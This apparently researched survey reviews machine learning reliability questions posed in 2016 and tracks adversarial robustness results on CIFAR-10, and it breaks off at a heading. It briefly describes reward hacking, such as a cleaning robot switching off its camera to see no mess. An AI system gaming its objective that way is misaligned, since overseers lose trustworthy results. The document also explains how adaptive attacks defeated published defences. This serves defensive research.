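# Machine learning reliability problems posed around 2016: what progressed, what stalled, what was reframed

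## What the 2016 workshops and papers asked

Machine learning reliability research studies whether a computer system that has learned from examples keeps working outside the conditions in which its developers trained and tested it. In 2016 and 2017, a small group of researchers wrote down many of the field's open questions in the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and in the calls for papers of three workshops, each titled Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. Ten years of later work make it possible to ask which of those questions researchers have answered, which they still ask in the same words, and which they have replaced with others.

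### Why a good test score can mislead

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs by the animal they show. Developers train it rather than write its rules by hand. They collect examples, label each correctly, and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers (its parameters) until its answers mostly match the labels. A neural network, the usual kind of classifier since the early 2010s, uses its parameters to compute a score for each category. It converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one and outputs the most probable category. Training adjusts the parameters slightly, over many rounds, to make the correct labels more probable.

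A network can memorise its training examples, so developers measure its accuracy on a test set of examples held back from training. Let p₀ be the distribution that produced the training data, meaning all the possible inputs and labels and how often each occurs. If the *n* test examples also come independently from p₀, the accuracy *a* measured on them estimates the accuracy on all of p₀, with a standard error of √(*a*(1−*a*)/*n*). For 90% accuracy on 10,000 examples, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. But the formula puts no limit on how far accuracy can fall when the system receives inputs from a different distribution, p*. Researchers call the difference between p₀ and p* distribution shift.

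Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University who helped to organise the first workshop, and his group wanted to judge the health of streams by counting the insects in them. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa, and the group trained a classifier that reached about 90% accuracy. Dietterich recounted in *AI in Open Worlds* (2024) that it was still unusable in the field. The United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and a net dragged through a stream also brings up leaves and trash. The classifier had to assign every object to one of its 54 categories, so it labelled leaves as insects. The group estimated how well a simple filter could separate unfamiliar specimens from the 54 known kinds. When set so that both error rates were equal, the filter accepted about one in five unfamiliar specimens and rejected about one in five familiar ones.

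Speech recognition had a similar weakness. In an August 2016 interview, Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, said that a recogniser trained on clear, unaccented American speech does very well on similar speech but terribly on accented or noisy recordings (Conn 2016, *Transcript*). The recognisers also gave high confidence scores to their wrong transcriptions, so users had no warning of the errors. They lost their calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right, as soon as the recordings changed.

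The failures with insects and accents were accidental, but an attacker can also deliberately make a model fail by altering its input, often imperceptibly. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and by 2016 adversarial examples were one of the most active topics in the field.

### The three calls for papers

Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford, circulated the first call for papers in April 2016, for a workshop on 23 June at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in New York. *CfP* (Steinhardt, 2016) set out three topics, including robustness and monitoring. Under robustness, Steinhardt asked how a system can withstand novel or adversarial inputs, how it can spot bad inputs and act conservatively when failure has serious consequences, and what to do when the training data depends on the system's own behaviour or on other agents. A spam filter faces this last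 problem, since spammers rewrite their messages in response to it. Under monitoring, he asked how humans can judge for themselves whether a large system still performs well, and how they can intervene when it does not.

The most demanding topic in the call was adaptation, or how systems can detect and adjust to large changes, such as "zero distributional overlap between train and test". Statisticians usually handled milder changes by reweighting the training data. They counted each training example with input *x* p\*(*x*)/p₀(*x*) times, where p\* is the input's frequency in use and p₀ is its frequency in training. Suppose 1% of 10,000 training recordings are noisy, but half of the recordings in use will be. Each noisy training recording then gets a weight of 50, and the 100 of them account for half of the total weight. If only one training recording is noisy, it accounts for half by itself.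 With no overlap, p₀(*x*) is zero for every input seen in use and the weight is undefined, so adaptation required something beyond this method. The method also assumes that the right label for a given input is the same in both settings, which nobody can check without labelled data from the new one.

The second workshop took place in Barcelona on 9 December 2016, at the conference then known as NIPS and now as NeurIPS. Steinhardt (2016), in the second *CfP*, expanded the list to five topics: robustness, awareness, adaptation, value learning and monitoring. Awareness, a new topic, covered the questions about a system's knowledge of its own limits: whether it can identify strange inputs, notice that the world has changed enough to require retraining, and detect that its confidence is off. Value learning, also new, covered how a system can learn what its users want when their wishes are complex,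 and how it should act while unsure of them. The robustness topic now included a question about corrupted training data. Some of the wording was also softer, with "zero" overlap changed to "low" overlap and the explicit mention of humans judging for themselves dropped from the monitoring question.

It is unclear how firmly value learning belonged on the list. The workshop description in the programme (NIPS, 2016) mentions only the other four aspects, but the programme also includes a talk by Anca Dragan on learning reliable objectives. Ian Goodfellow spoke on adversarial examples, and D. Sculley presented a scoring rubric for machine learning systems in commercial use. Yishay Mansour modelled robust prediction as a game in which an adversary corrupts the input using one of a finite set of rules and the predictor tries to answer correctly anyway. This setting allows efficient algorithms with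 near-optimal results, but it limits the adversary to a fixed set of attacks. The workshop attracted 29 papers, according to the page *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, a co-sponsor.

The third workshop returned to ICML and was scheduled for 11 August 2017 in Sydney (ICML, 2017). The final call, *CfP* (Weller, 2017), listed questions under seven headings, although its opening paragraph named only robustness, awareness and adaptation. Monitoring remained, and value learning was renamed "value alignment" with its questions unchanged. Two headings were new: reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose, and human factors, which covered what happens to a system's guarantees when the people around it behave badly or foolishly.

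Steinhardt and Adrian Weller of Cambridge organised all three workshops. Percy Liang of Stanford joined them for both events in 2016, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley for the second and third. Dietterich took part in the first, as did Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from very advanced AI. David Duvenaud of Toronto helped with Barcelona and Smitha Milli of Berkeley with Sydney. The group included both mainstream machine learning researchers and people who worried mainly about systems that did not yet exist.

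All three calls mention two much nearer-term applications, self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants. Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, added the power grid, stock trading and autonomous weapons, and argued that such systems must cope with "unknown unknowns", the aspects of the world that their models leave out. In Barcelona, Mykel Kochenderfer described how a collision avoidance system for aircraft was built and validated, in a field where regulators already expected a safety case.

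### The five concrete problems

On 22 June 2016, the day before the New York workshop, Google announced *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper with a partly overlapping agenda. Its six authors, including Steinhardt, came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. They wanted to move a debate about superintelligence onto problems that people could already run experiments on. In the announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) described these problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

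"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts the problems by where a design goes wrong and illustrates each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Many of the examples involve reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and learns from a numerical reward.

The designer may write down the wrong objective. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room has no reason to steer around a vase. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called such damage a negative side effect. Penalising the robot for breaking vases protects only vases, while penalising every change to the room would also make the robot resist changes that other people make. The paper proposed comparing the outcome with what would have happened had the robot done nothing, but noted that suddenly doing nothing may cause harm if the robot is carrying something heavy. Reward hacking also starts from a wrong objective.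 For example, a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can switch off its camera. The paper suggested that reward hacking would become more common as systems grew more capable, because a complicated reward has more loopholes and a stronger agent finds more of them.

A designer may instead know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough. Someone who inspected the office for hours could judge the cleaning robot's work well, but nobody can do that for every training example. The robot has to learn from signs that are easy to check, such as visible dirt, plus an occasional thorough inspection. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" named this problem scalable oversight.

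Harm can also come from the learning itself, even under a correct objective. The problem of safe exploration is, for example, how a robot can try new mopping strategies without ever putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Programmers had ruled out some disasters by hand, such as robot helicopters flying too low, but they could do this only for disasters they had thought of. The fifth problem, distribution shift, is where the paper comes closest to the workshops. A model trained on one distribution, p₀, and used on another, p*, should often perform well on p* and should detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a human. Machine learning usually promises good performance only if the training and use distributions match exactly. The paper calls this promise "extremely brittle" because the condition is hard to check and seldom holds.

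### What would have counted as an answer

The workshop organisers had a different idea of success from Amodei and colleagues. The organisers sought methods that are "principled or can provide performance guarantees" in the first call and "assurances of reliability" in the second. Taylor and Critch went further in a research agenda of the same year (Taylor, 2016), requiring that solutions still work on systems far more capable than those of the day and rejecting any that depend on the system failing to discover some fact or strategy. Amodei and colleagues asked for much less at first. They ended their discussion of each problem with proposed experiments, some deliberately easy, and described harder versions to try afterwards.

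The table's last column follows those proposed experiments where the paper has one. The calls contain no tests of success, so the entries for the remaining questions are inferred from their wording.

| Question, in brief | Who posed it | What would have counted as an answer in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Can a system withstand inputs that someone has altered to fool it? | ICML 2016, NIPS 2016, ICML 2017 | Accuracy that holds up against attackers who know the defence, or a proof that it must |
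| Can it learn from partly corrupted training data? | NIPS 2016, ICML 2017 | A training method whose error stays small when an adversary controls a known share of the data |
| What if the training data reacts to the system, or to other agents? | ICML 2016, NIPS 2016, ICML 2017 | A method that stays accurate while users adjust their behaviour to it |
| Can it recognise strange inputs and hold back? | ICML 2016, NIPS 2016, ICML 2017, Amodei and colleagues | Few missed novelties and few false alarms, on kinds of input absent from training |
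| Does it know when its confidence is wrong? | NIPS 2016, ICML 2017, Amodei and colleagues | A speech recogniser, trained on standard data, with good calibration on noisy and accented speech and no loss on the original test |
| Can it keep working, or adjust, after a large change in its environment? | ICML 2016, NIPS 2016, ICML 2017, Amodei and colleagues | Accuracy on new data close to accuracy on the old, or a reliable estimate of the drop without new labels |
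| Can it learn what its users value, and act well while unsure? | NIPS 2016, ICML 2017 | A learned objective that users still endorse in situations they never rated |
| Can people monitor a large system and step in? | ICML 2016, NIPS 2016, ICML 2017 | Tools with which operators catch failures in time to act |
| Can designers prevent reward hacking? | Amodei and colleagues, ICML 2017 | Agents that pursue the real goal in simulated worlds where they could fool their own sensors |
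| Can an agent avoid side effects that nobody listed? | Amodei and colleagues | Avoiding obstacles in a fresh random layout each time, without instructions to do so, and later in entirely new applications |
| Can it learn from scarce human judgement? | Amodei and colleagues | Learning nearly as fast with reward on a random 10% of episodes as with reward on all of them |
| Can it explore without causing disasters? | Amodei and colleagues | One design that avoids catastrophe across a broad suite of different test environments |
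| Do guarantees survive contact with real people? | ICML 2017 | Performance bounds that allow for mistaken or hostile users |

Some rows are much easier to score than others. The 10% experiment includes a number and a control condition, while "Tools with which operators catch failures in time" includes neither, so two fair-minded readers could disagree about whether the same monitoring system qualifies.

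### The grading rule

None of these documents defines progress, so the rule here is this reference's own. It has three grades.

A question has *progressed* if a measure that researchers chose early either moved most of the way to its maximum or reached a level that deployments rely on, and the gain survived re-testing. Re-testing matters most for security questions. A defence can score well simply because its inventors tried weak attacks on it, so the score means little until somebody else has tried stronger ones.

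A question has *stalled* if researchers still ask it in the same form and the measure remains far from its ceiling, no matter how much work has gone into the question.

A question counts as *reframed* if researchers now mostly work on a changed version of it. Reframing was common, even among the people who posed the questions. Steinhardt, for example, co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a new list that regrouped the field under robustness, monitoring, alignment and hazards of deployment. Such lists were still appearing in 2026, including the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

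If scores on the original test barely change while most researchers switch to a related problem, the question has both stalled and been reframed, and reporting only one of these would be misleading.

Applying the rule takes judgement, especially in choosing the ceiling. Suppose a score rises from 40% to 70%. With a ceiling of 100%, it has covered half the distance. If the highest achievable score is 90%, perhaps because some test labels are wrong, it has covered three fifths, which could change the grade. The rule also favours the position of Amodei and colleagues over Taylor's, because it counts reaching a level that deployments rely on as progress. Someone who wants solutions to hold for far more capable systems could reasonably disagree.

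The organisers did not give their questions the deadlines, probabilities or success criteria that a forecast would include. A question still open in 2026 is therefore not late, and its state cannot prove the organisers right or wrong.

Hindsight is a problem too. Someone grading in 2026 knows which tests became popular and which methods won, and can easily interpret a vague question from 2016 to fit whatever researchers later delivered. Using measures that were fixed early only partly helps, because the early measures people still remember are the ones researchers kept working on.

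A benchmark is always narrower than the question behind it. Steinhardt asked about "novel or potentially adversarial inputs", which covers stickers on road signs, unfamiliar accents and attacks that nobody had yet invented. A typical test of adversarial robustness uses small images and allows one kind of change to their pixels, up to a fixed size. A high score on such a test may overstate how much of the question researchers have answered, and a low score can understate it if the test lets the attacker do more than real attackers can.

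## Ten years of scores on one adversarial image test

Among the problems posed in 2016, withstanding altered inputs has one of the most detailed records of scores, much of it from a single test. The test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, including cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers scale to run from 0 to 1.

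The attacker may change all 3,072 numbers, but each by at most 8/255, about 3% of the range from darkest to brightest. This limit is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where δ is the list of changes and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change, ignoring sign. The attacker also knows the model completely, including its parameters. Rules like these form a threat model, which states what an attacker may change, know and aim for. A model's robust accuracy is the share of the 10,000 test images that it classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. Its clean accuracy is its score on the unaltered images.

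Researchers chose the limit of 8/255 so that an image's correct label should stay the same. Real attackers can also rotate or recolour an image, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) calls robustness to these small changes necessary but not sufficient. Even so, ordinary networks fail the test completely; one with a clean accuracy of 94.78% has a robust accuracy of zero.

### Why small changes add up

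A simple model shows how changes this small can matter. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 inputs by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and labels the image "cat" if the total is above zero. An attacker can lower the total by subtracting 8/255 from each input with a positive weight and adding 8/255 to each input with a negative one. Each change lowers the total by only 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, but all 3,072 together lower it by about 0.96. Any cat image whose original total was below 0.96 is now misclassified.

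Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down, the total typically moves by about 0.017. The attacker's change moves it √3,072 times as far, or about 55 times. This is why a classifier can handle noisy photographs well and still fail when an attacker changes each input by no more than the noise did.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues, argues that the combined effect of small changes to a model's inputs grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each change stays the same. Even a simple linear model therefore has adversarial examples if it has enough inputs, so the weakness need not come from anything peculiar to neural networks.

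### Training on attacked images

The most successful defence so far is to attack the training images and teach the model to classify them correctly anyway. Aleksander Madry and colleagues set out the standard version of this method, adversarial training, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It treats training as a contest between two optimisers:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

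Here *x* is a training image, *y* its correct label and f_θ the network with parameters θ. The loss L grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. The inner part searches for the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even with that change.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with an attack called projected gradient descent. The attack starts from a random δ within the limit. It then computes the gradient, which shows whether increasing each of the 3,072 numbers would raise or lower the loss, and moves every number by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used ten steps of 2/255 per image.

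Midway through such an attack, one pixel's red value might be 7/255 above its original level, and raising it further would increase the loss, according to the gradient. Adding 2/255 brings the change to 9/255, which exceeds the limit, so the attack reduces it to 8/255. This reduction is the projection in the method's name. A blue value elsewhere might be 3/255 above its original level, but lowering it would increase the loss, so the attack subtracts 2/255, leaving a change of 1/255. The attack updates all the values at once, then computes a new gradient. After the tenth step, training adjusts the network's parameters using the attacked image and its original label.

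The linear cat classifier's gradient never changes direction, so the attack soon reaches the worst case. A neural network's gradient changes as the image does, so the attack takes small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. With this extra work, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

Madry and colleagues' networks resisted strong attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The team had not done as well on CIFAR-10 but hoped that robust models were "within current reach".

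### A common set of attacks

Checking every allowed change to an image is computationally infeasible for networks of useful size, so researchers try some attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This count is an upper bound on the number of images for which the model is robust, because a better attack might fool it on more of them. A proof of robustness gives a lower bound. An attack with too few steps or a badly chosen step size can make a fragile model look strong, and for years each team picked the attacks and settings used to test its own defence. More than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples had appeared by the time Croce and colleagues wrote, and it was often unclear which defences worked.

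Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein offered a standard suite, AutoAttack, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It consists of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their step size automatically. They try to raise different losses, one of which does not depend on the scale of the network's scores. The third attack looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, so it can catch models that seem robust only because their gradients are useless to an attacker. Each attack runs only on images on which the earlier attacks failed, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

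Croce, Hein and six colleagues built a public leaderboard, RobustBench, around the AutoAttack suite. They ran the suite on each model themselves and accepted only models on which they expected it to be reliable. An accepted model must not have gradients that are zero almost everywhere, use randomness in its answers, or solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image. Defences that break these conditions often make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust, and evaluating them requires an attack designed for the particular defence.

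AutoAttack can still overestimate a model's robustness, so the leaderboard also shows each model's lowest score under any attack. These lower scores have changed the ranking. In 2021, a network based on differential equations scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Attackers then tested it on altered images they had made for the ordinary robust network it was built on, and its score dropped to 64.20%. If RobustBench ranked models by AutoAttack alone, this one would have been first until 2024, and a model called MeanSparse would be first now, at 75.28%. A stronger attack lowered MeanSparse's score to 73.10%.

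### The record from 2017 to 2026

The table gives the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench at the end of each year, using the lowest known score for each model. Early models have also been tested with the attacks used on recent models, so the weaker attacks of 2017 do not inflate that year's figure.

| Year | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same model | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
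| 2017 | 44.04% | 87.14% | Adversarial training |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | Extra photographs without labels |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | Larger network and better training settings, again with extra photographs |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | More varied alterations of the training images |
| 2022 | 66.56% | 92.23% | No new record |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 50 million synthetic images and a revised network design |
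| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic images and a larger network |
| 2025–2026 | 73.71% | 93.68% | No newer model on the leaderboard |

Extra training data raised scores more than larger networks did. Several teams used the same design, WideResNet-70-16, whose numbers give its depth and width. In 2020 it scored 57.14% with the standard 50,000 training images and 65.87% with extra photographs, a gain of almost nine points. Switching to this network from a much smaller one in the same family gained about three points when both used the extra photographs.

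Later work replaced the extra photographs with synthetic images from a generative model. The same design scored 64.20% with one million synthetic images and 66.10% with 100 million, both in 2021. In 2023 it scored 70.69% with 50 million images from a better generator. The teams also changed other training settings, so these differences are only a rough guide to the effect of each change.

The score rose by more than 15 points in the first two years of the series and by about 14 in the next five. It has not risen on the leaderboard since. By 2021 the test was well known enough that forecasters registered predictions of the score. Because the leaderboard depends on people submitting models, the lack of improvement could mean either that the problem became too hard or that researchers lost interest in it.

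### How high the score can go

Bartoldson and colleagues, who hold the 2024 record, wanted to know whether more computing power would finish the job. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss on attacked test images. With synthetic images as good as real ones, their main formula becomes

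L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second as the data grows. E is what remains with an unlimited supply of both. For synthetic images of lower quality, B and E are larger. The formula also predicted the results for two image generators that the team had left out when fitting it.

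It showed that the previous record holders had used too large a network and too few images. With the same amount of training computation, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59%, while the earlier one, with 267 million, had reached 70.69%. A network trained with more computation, over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, reached 73.71%.

The formula's long-range prediction is much less encouraging, with robust accuracy rising slowly and leveling off near 90%. The team estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024. This extrapolates to hundreds of millions of times the computation used to set the record, so the exact figure deserves little trust. It also assumes 2024 training methods. The team concluded that real progress needed better algorithms and network designs.

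To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three members of the team labelled both the attacked images and the originals. They did about 25 percentage points better on the originals, so some of the attacks had fooled people too. Assuming that people would label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, the team estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%, close to where the curve levels off.

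The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer showed the labelled object. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers identified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. One attacked image of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse. A model that gives such an image another label is marked wrong, even if people would choose the same one.

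Without the invalid images, the model's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%. The model's score was bound to rise because the team looked for invalid images only among those the model had got wrong. The human estimate relies on three people who all worked on the project, and on an assumption about the other 7,371 images that nobody checked. The attacks were also aimed at the network, so the results don't measure how well people would do against attacks aimed at them. Still, the examples are enough to establish that an attack on a robust network at 8/255 can sometimes change what an image shows, which the test's designers had meant to rule out.

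The progress shown by the 2024 record depends more on the starting point than on the ceiling. The record covers 53% of the distance from 44.04% to 100%, or 64% of the distance from 44.04% to 90.46%. Ordinary networks, the only kind most developers had in 2016, score zero. From zero, the record covers 74% of the distance to 100% and 81% of the distance to 90.46%.

### The cost in clean accuracy

These gains have a drawback that robustness papers seldom state. The papers usually compare a new robust model with earlier robust models, not with an ordinary classifier. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculated the difference between robust and ordinary classifiers for 186 models on RobustBench, 98 of them from the CIFAR-10 test with the 8/255 limit.

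The 98 models average 87.49% on unaltered images, 12.01 points below the best ordinary classifier's 99.50%. Part of this gap exists because the best ordinary classifiers use newer designs. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.59 points. For more than half of the models, he had to use a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Leaving those models out hardly changed the result.

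The most robust models lose less accuracy on unaltered images. The top ten trail the best ordinary classifier by 5.85 points on average, and in the table above clean accuracy rises along with robust accuracy. Still, the 2024 record holder makes about twelve times as many mistakes on unaltered images as the best ordinary classifier, 6.32% against 0.50%. It is only about one point less accurate than the ordinary network that RobustBench lists for comparison, but that network is much smaller and did not have 300 million synthetic images to learn from, so the comparison understates the robust model's loss. A company that expects few attacks could reasonably decide that the added robustness does not justify the extra mistakes.

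The gap to ordinary networks of similar design is larger on harder tests. It averages 17.47 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories, it averages 8.52 points, even though that test allows changes only half as large.

### A higher score under a different protocol

In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues) reported a robust accuracy of 76.63%, above the RobustBench record, without adversarial training. The network's clean accuracy was 86.81%, and the method used less than a three-hundredth of the computation that the 2024 record took. The network is built from oscillators, units whose state is a direction that rotates over time. Neighbouring oscillators pull one another into alignment, which may keep a small disturbance in one place from spreading. The team first trained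 the network without labels, by having it predict its own internal description of one altered copy of an image from another copy. They then trained it on the labelled images in the usual way.

The two robust scores come from different protocols. The oscillators start in random positions, so the network can give different answers to the same image, and RobustBench does not accept such models. Habibi and colleagues used a version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, which has two attacks, both based on gradients, while the standard version has four. Because a single gradient depends partly on chance, each attack averages the gradient over 20 random starts before taking a step.

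Further tests by Habibi and colleagues suggest that 76.63% is too high. They made altered images by attacking an unrelated ordinary network, then tested the oscillator network on them, and its robust accuracy fell to 70.59%. An attack designed on a different network should normally work less well than one with full access to the target, so the direct attack probably missed some weaknesses. The lower figure is below the RobustBench record, and the team wrote that stronger attacks might reduce the score further. They also trained a version without randomness, which scored 76.81% under the same two attacks. Running the standard four attacks on that version would give a fairer comparison.

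The method would be interesting even at 70%. An ordinary network scored close to zero with or without the label-free training, while the oscillator network reached 64.98% without it, so most of the robustness seems to come from the network's design. But the effect is fragile. The successful version uses oscillators that rotate in two dimensions, and with four dimensions, clean accuracy rose to 92% but robust accuracy fell to nearly zero.

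### Why the problem persists

Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers an explanation that starts from the set of all possible images that a network would confidently classify as a cat. For an ordinary network, this set includes cat photographs and a vast number of images that look like television static.

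To explore this set, the three researchers generated random noise and adjusted it step by step until the network was more than 90% confident that the image showed a cat. They repeated this many times and measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. Their main measure is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance in one direction. If images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is ten. The ratio was about 10 for real photographs of one category and about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for the images that an ordinary network assigned to one category.

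Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every point in the space of images. Any photograph of a dog then has an image nearby that the network confidently classifies as a cat, and an attacker only has to find it. If they are right, a robust network needs categories with far fewer dimensions. They tested this on 18 networks from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard and found that the more robust ones had lower-dimensional categories. The best still had a ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times that of real photographs. In a few of their lowest-dimensional categories, the adjusted noise began to look like a recognisable horse or dog.

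The evidence fits the account but does not establish that high dimension causes the weakness. Adversarial training changes many properties of a network at once, and a lower dimension could be a by-product of robustness. The measure may also partly restate the closeness it is meant to explain. Random noise already varies in all 3,072 directions. If a slight push turns noise into a "cat", the adjusted images keep almost all of that variety, and the ratio comes out high because the set was close to the noise.

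The researchers also calculated the distances for an idealised set shaped like an ellipsoid. The average squared distance from a random point fell from about 500 for a set with few dimensions to about 50 for one that extends in all of them. An attacker who changes every number by 8/255 covers a squared distance of only 3. In this idealised case, more dimensions bring the set closer, but not close enough for the attacks that succeed in practice to reach it.

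The main older alternative is Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that a network behaves almost like the linear cat classifier near any given image, so many tiny changes add up. It explains why attacks that take a single step along the gradient succeed. It also offers a reason why images made to fool one network often fool another, which *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) summarises as different networks converging on much the same linear classifier.

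*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation directly. Many networks are made of linear pieces, and the paper's method finds the exact boundaries between pieces along a line between two images. If the linear explanation were right, a photograph and its altered version should lie on the same piece. They lay on different ones, and the path towards the altered version crossed significantly more boundaries than a path in a random direction. This counts against the explanation as Goodfellow and colleagues stated it. A weaker form could still be true, since neighbouring pieces may slope in nearly the same direction, and then the small changes would still add up.

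The two explanations are compatible in the simplest case. The linear cat classifier answers "cat" for every image on one side of a boundary, and that side extends in all 3,072 dimensions. The explanations differ more in the remedies they suggest. The linear one implies that networks need to respond less linearly to their inputs. Salvatore and colleagues' account adds that networks must learn to assign low confidence to the enormous number of images that show nothing at all, which adversarial training has so far only partly taught them to do.

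## What happened when published defences were attacked again

From 2017 onwards, researchers took published defences, attacked them again under the rules their inventors had set, and reported the new scores.

A successful repeat attack can show that a defence's claimed gain was false. If a paper reports a robust accuracy of 50%, and someone then finds permitted changes that fool the classifier on 95% of the images, the true figure is at most 5%. Anyone can confirm this by running the altered images through the classifier. The attack does not show whether a different defence, or even a repaired version of the same one, would hold. A failed attack proves even less, because the attackers may have missed something.

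### Detectors that caught only familiar attacks

By 2017, most attempts to classify altered images correctly had failed, and several groups were trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose this approach. They first used a strong standard attack by someone unaware of the detector, and six of the ten already worked much less well than their inventors believed.

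"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" (2017) tested ten detectors against attacks designed to fool the classifier and the detector together. Five detectors gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data. An attacker who lacked the detector's parameters could still succeed by training a copy and attacking that.

One of the ten defences retrained a classifier of handwritten digits with an eleventh category for altered images. It caught 98.5% of the altered digits when the attacker did not know about the defence. An attacker who did know succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger. The classifier had learned to recognise altered images produced by one attack rather than adversarial examples in general.

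An adaptive attack is designed against one particular defence by someone who knows how that defence works. Defences that had faced only ready-made attacks began to look untested.

### Blocking the search without protecting the model

Some defences fail because they block an attacker's search program but leave the model as fragile as before. Suppose the developer of the linear cat classifier from the previous section rounds each of the 3,072 inputs to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Raising a value from 0.62 to 0.63 now has no effect, since both round to 0.6. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so projected gradient descent has no direction to follow and fails to find an adversarial example.

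An attacker now shifts every input by 8/255, or 0.031, in the harmful direction. If the values are evenly spread, about 31% of them cross a rounding boundary and jump by 0.1, so the average shift after rounding is still 0.031. The classifier's total falls by about 0.96, as it did without the rounding. To find this change, the attacker only has to compute the gradient as if the rounding were absent and then try the result on the real classifier.

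*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) named this effect and described three forms of it. Rounding and similar steps "shatter" the gradient, leaving it missing or wrong. Defences that alter the image at random make the gradient unreliable, because a gradient computed for one random draw can be wrong for the next. Attackers respond by averaging over many draws. In defences that pass the image through a very long computation, the gradient can shrink towards zero or grow extremely large, so attackers substitute a simpler computation when they calculate the gradient.

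"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference. All nine were presented as resisting attackers with full knowledge of the model, but none came with a proof of robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

Two defences, adversarial training and a closely related method with more modest claims, kept their claimed accuracy when attacked again. Adversarial training scored 47% on CIFAR-10, close to the RobustBench figure for 2017. Repeat attacks can therefore also build confidence in a defence, if enough capable people try to break it and fail.

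Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs that a gradient-based search for errors is not working properly. For example, a single large step may work better than many small ones, or random guessing may find errors that the search missed. Other researchers began to treat a defence as properly tested if it showed none of these signs, but the list does not cover every case, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

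### Thirteen defences with better tests

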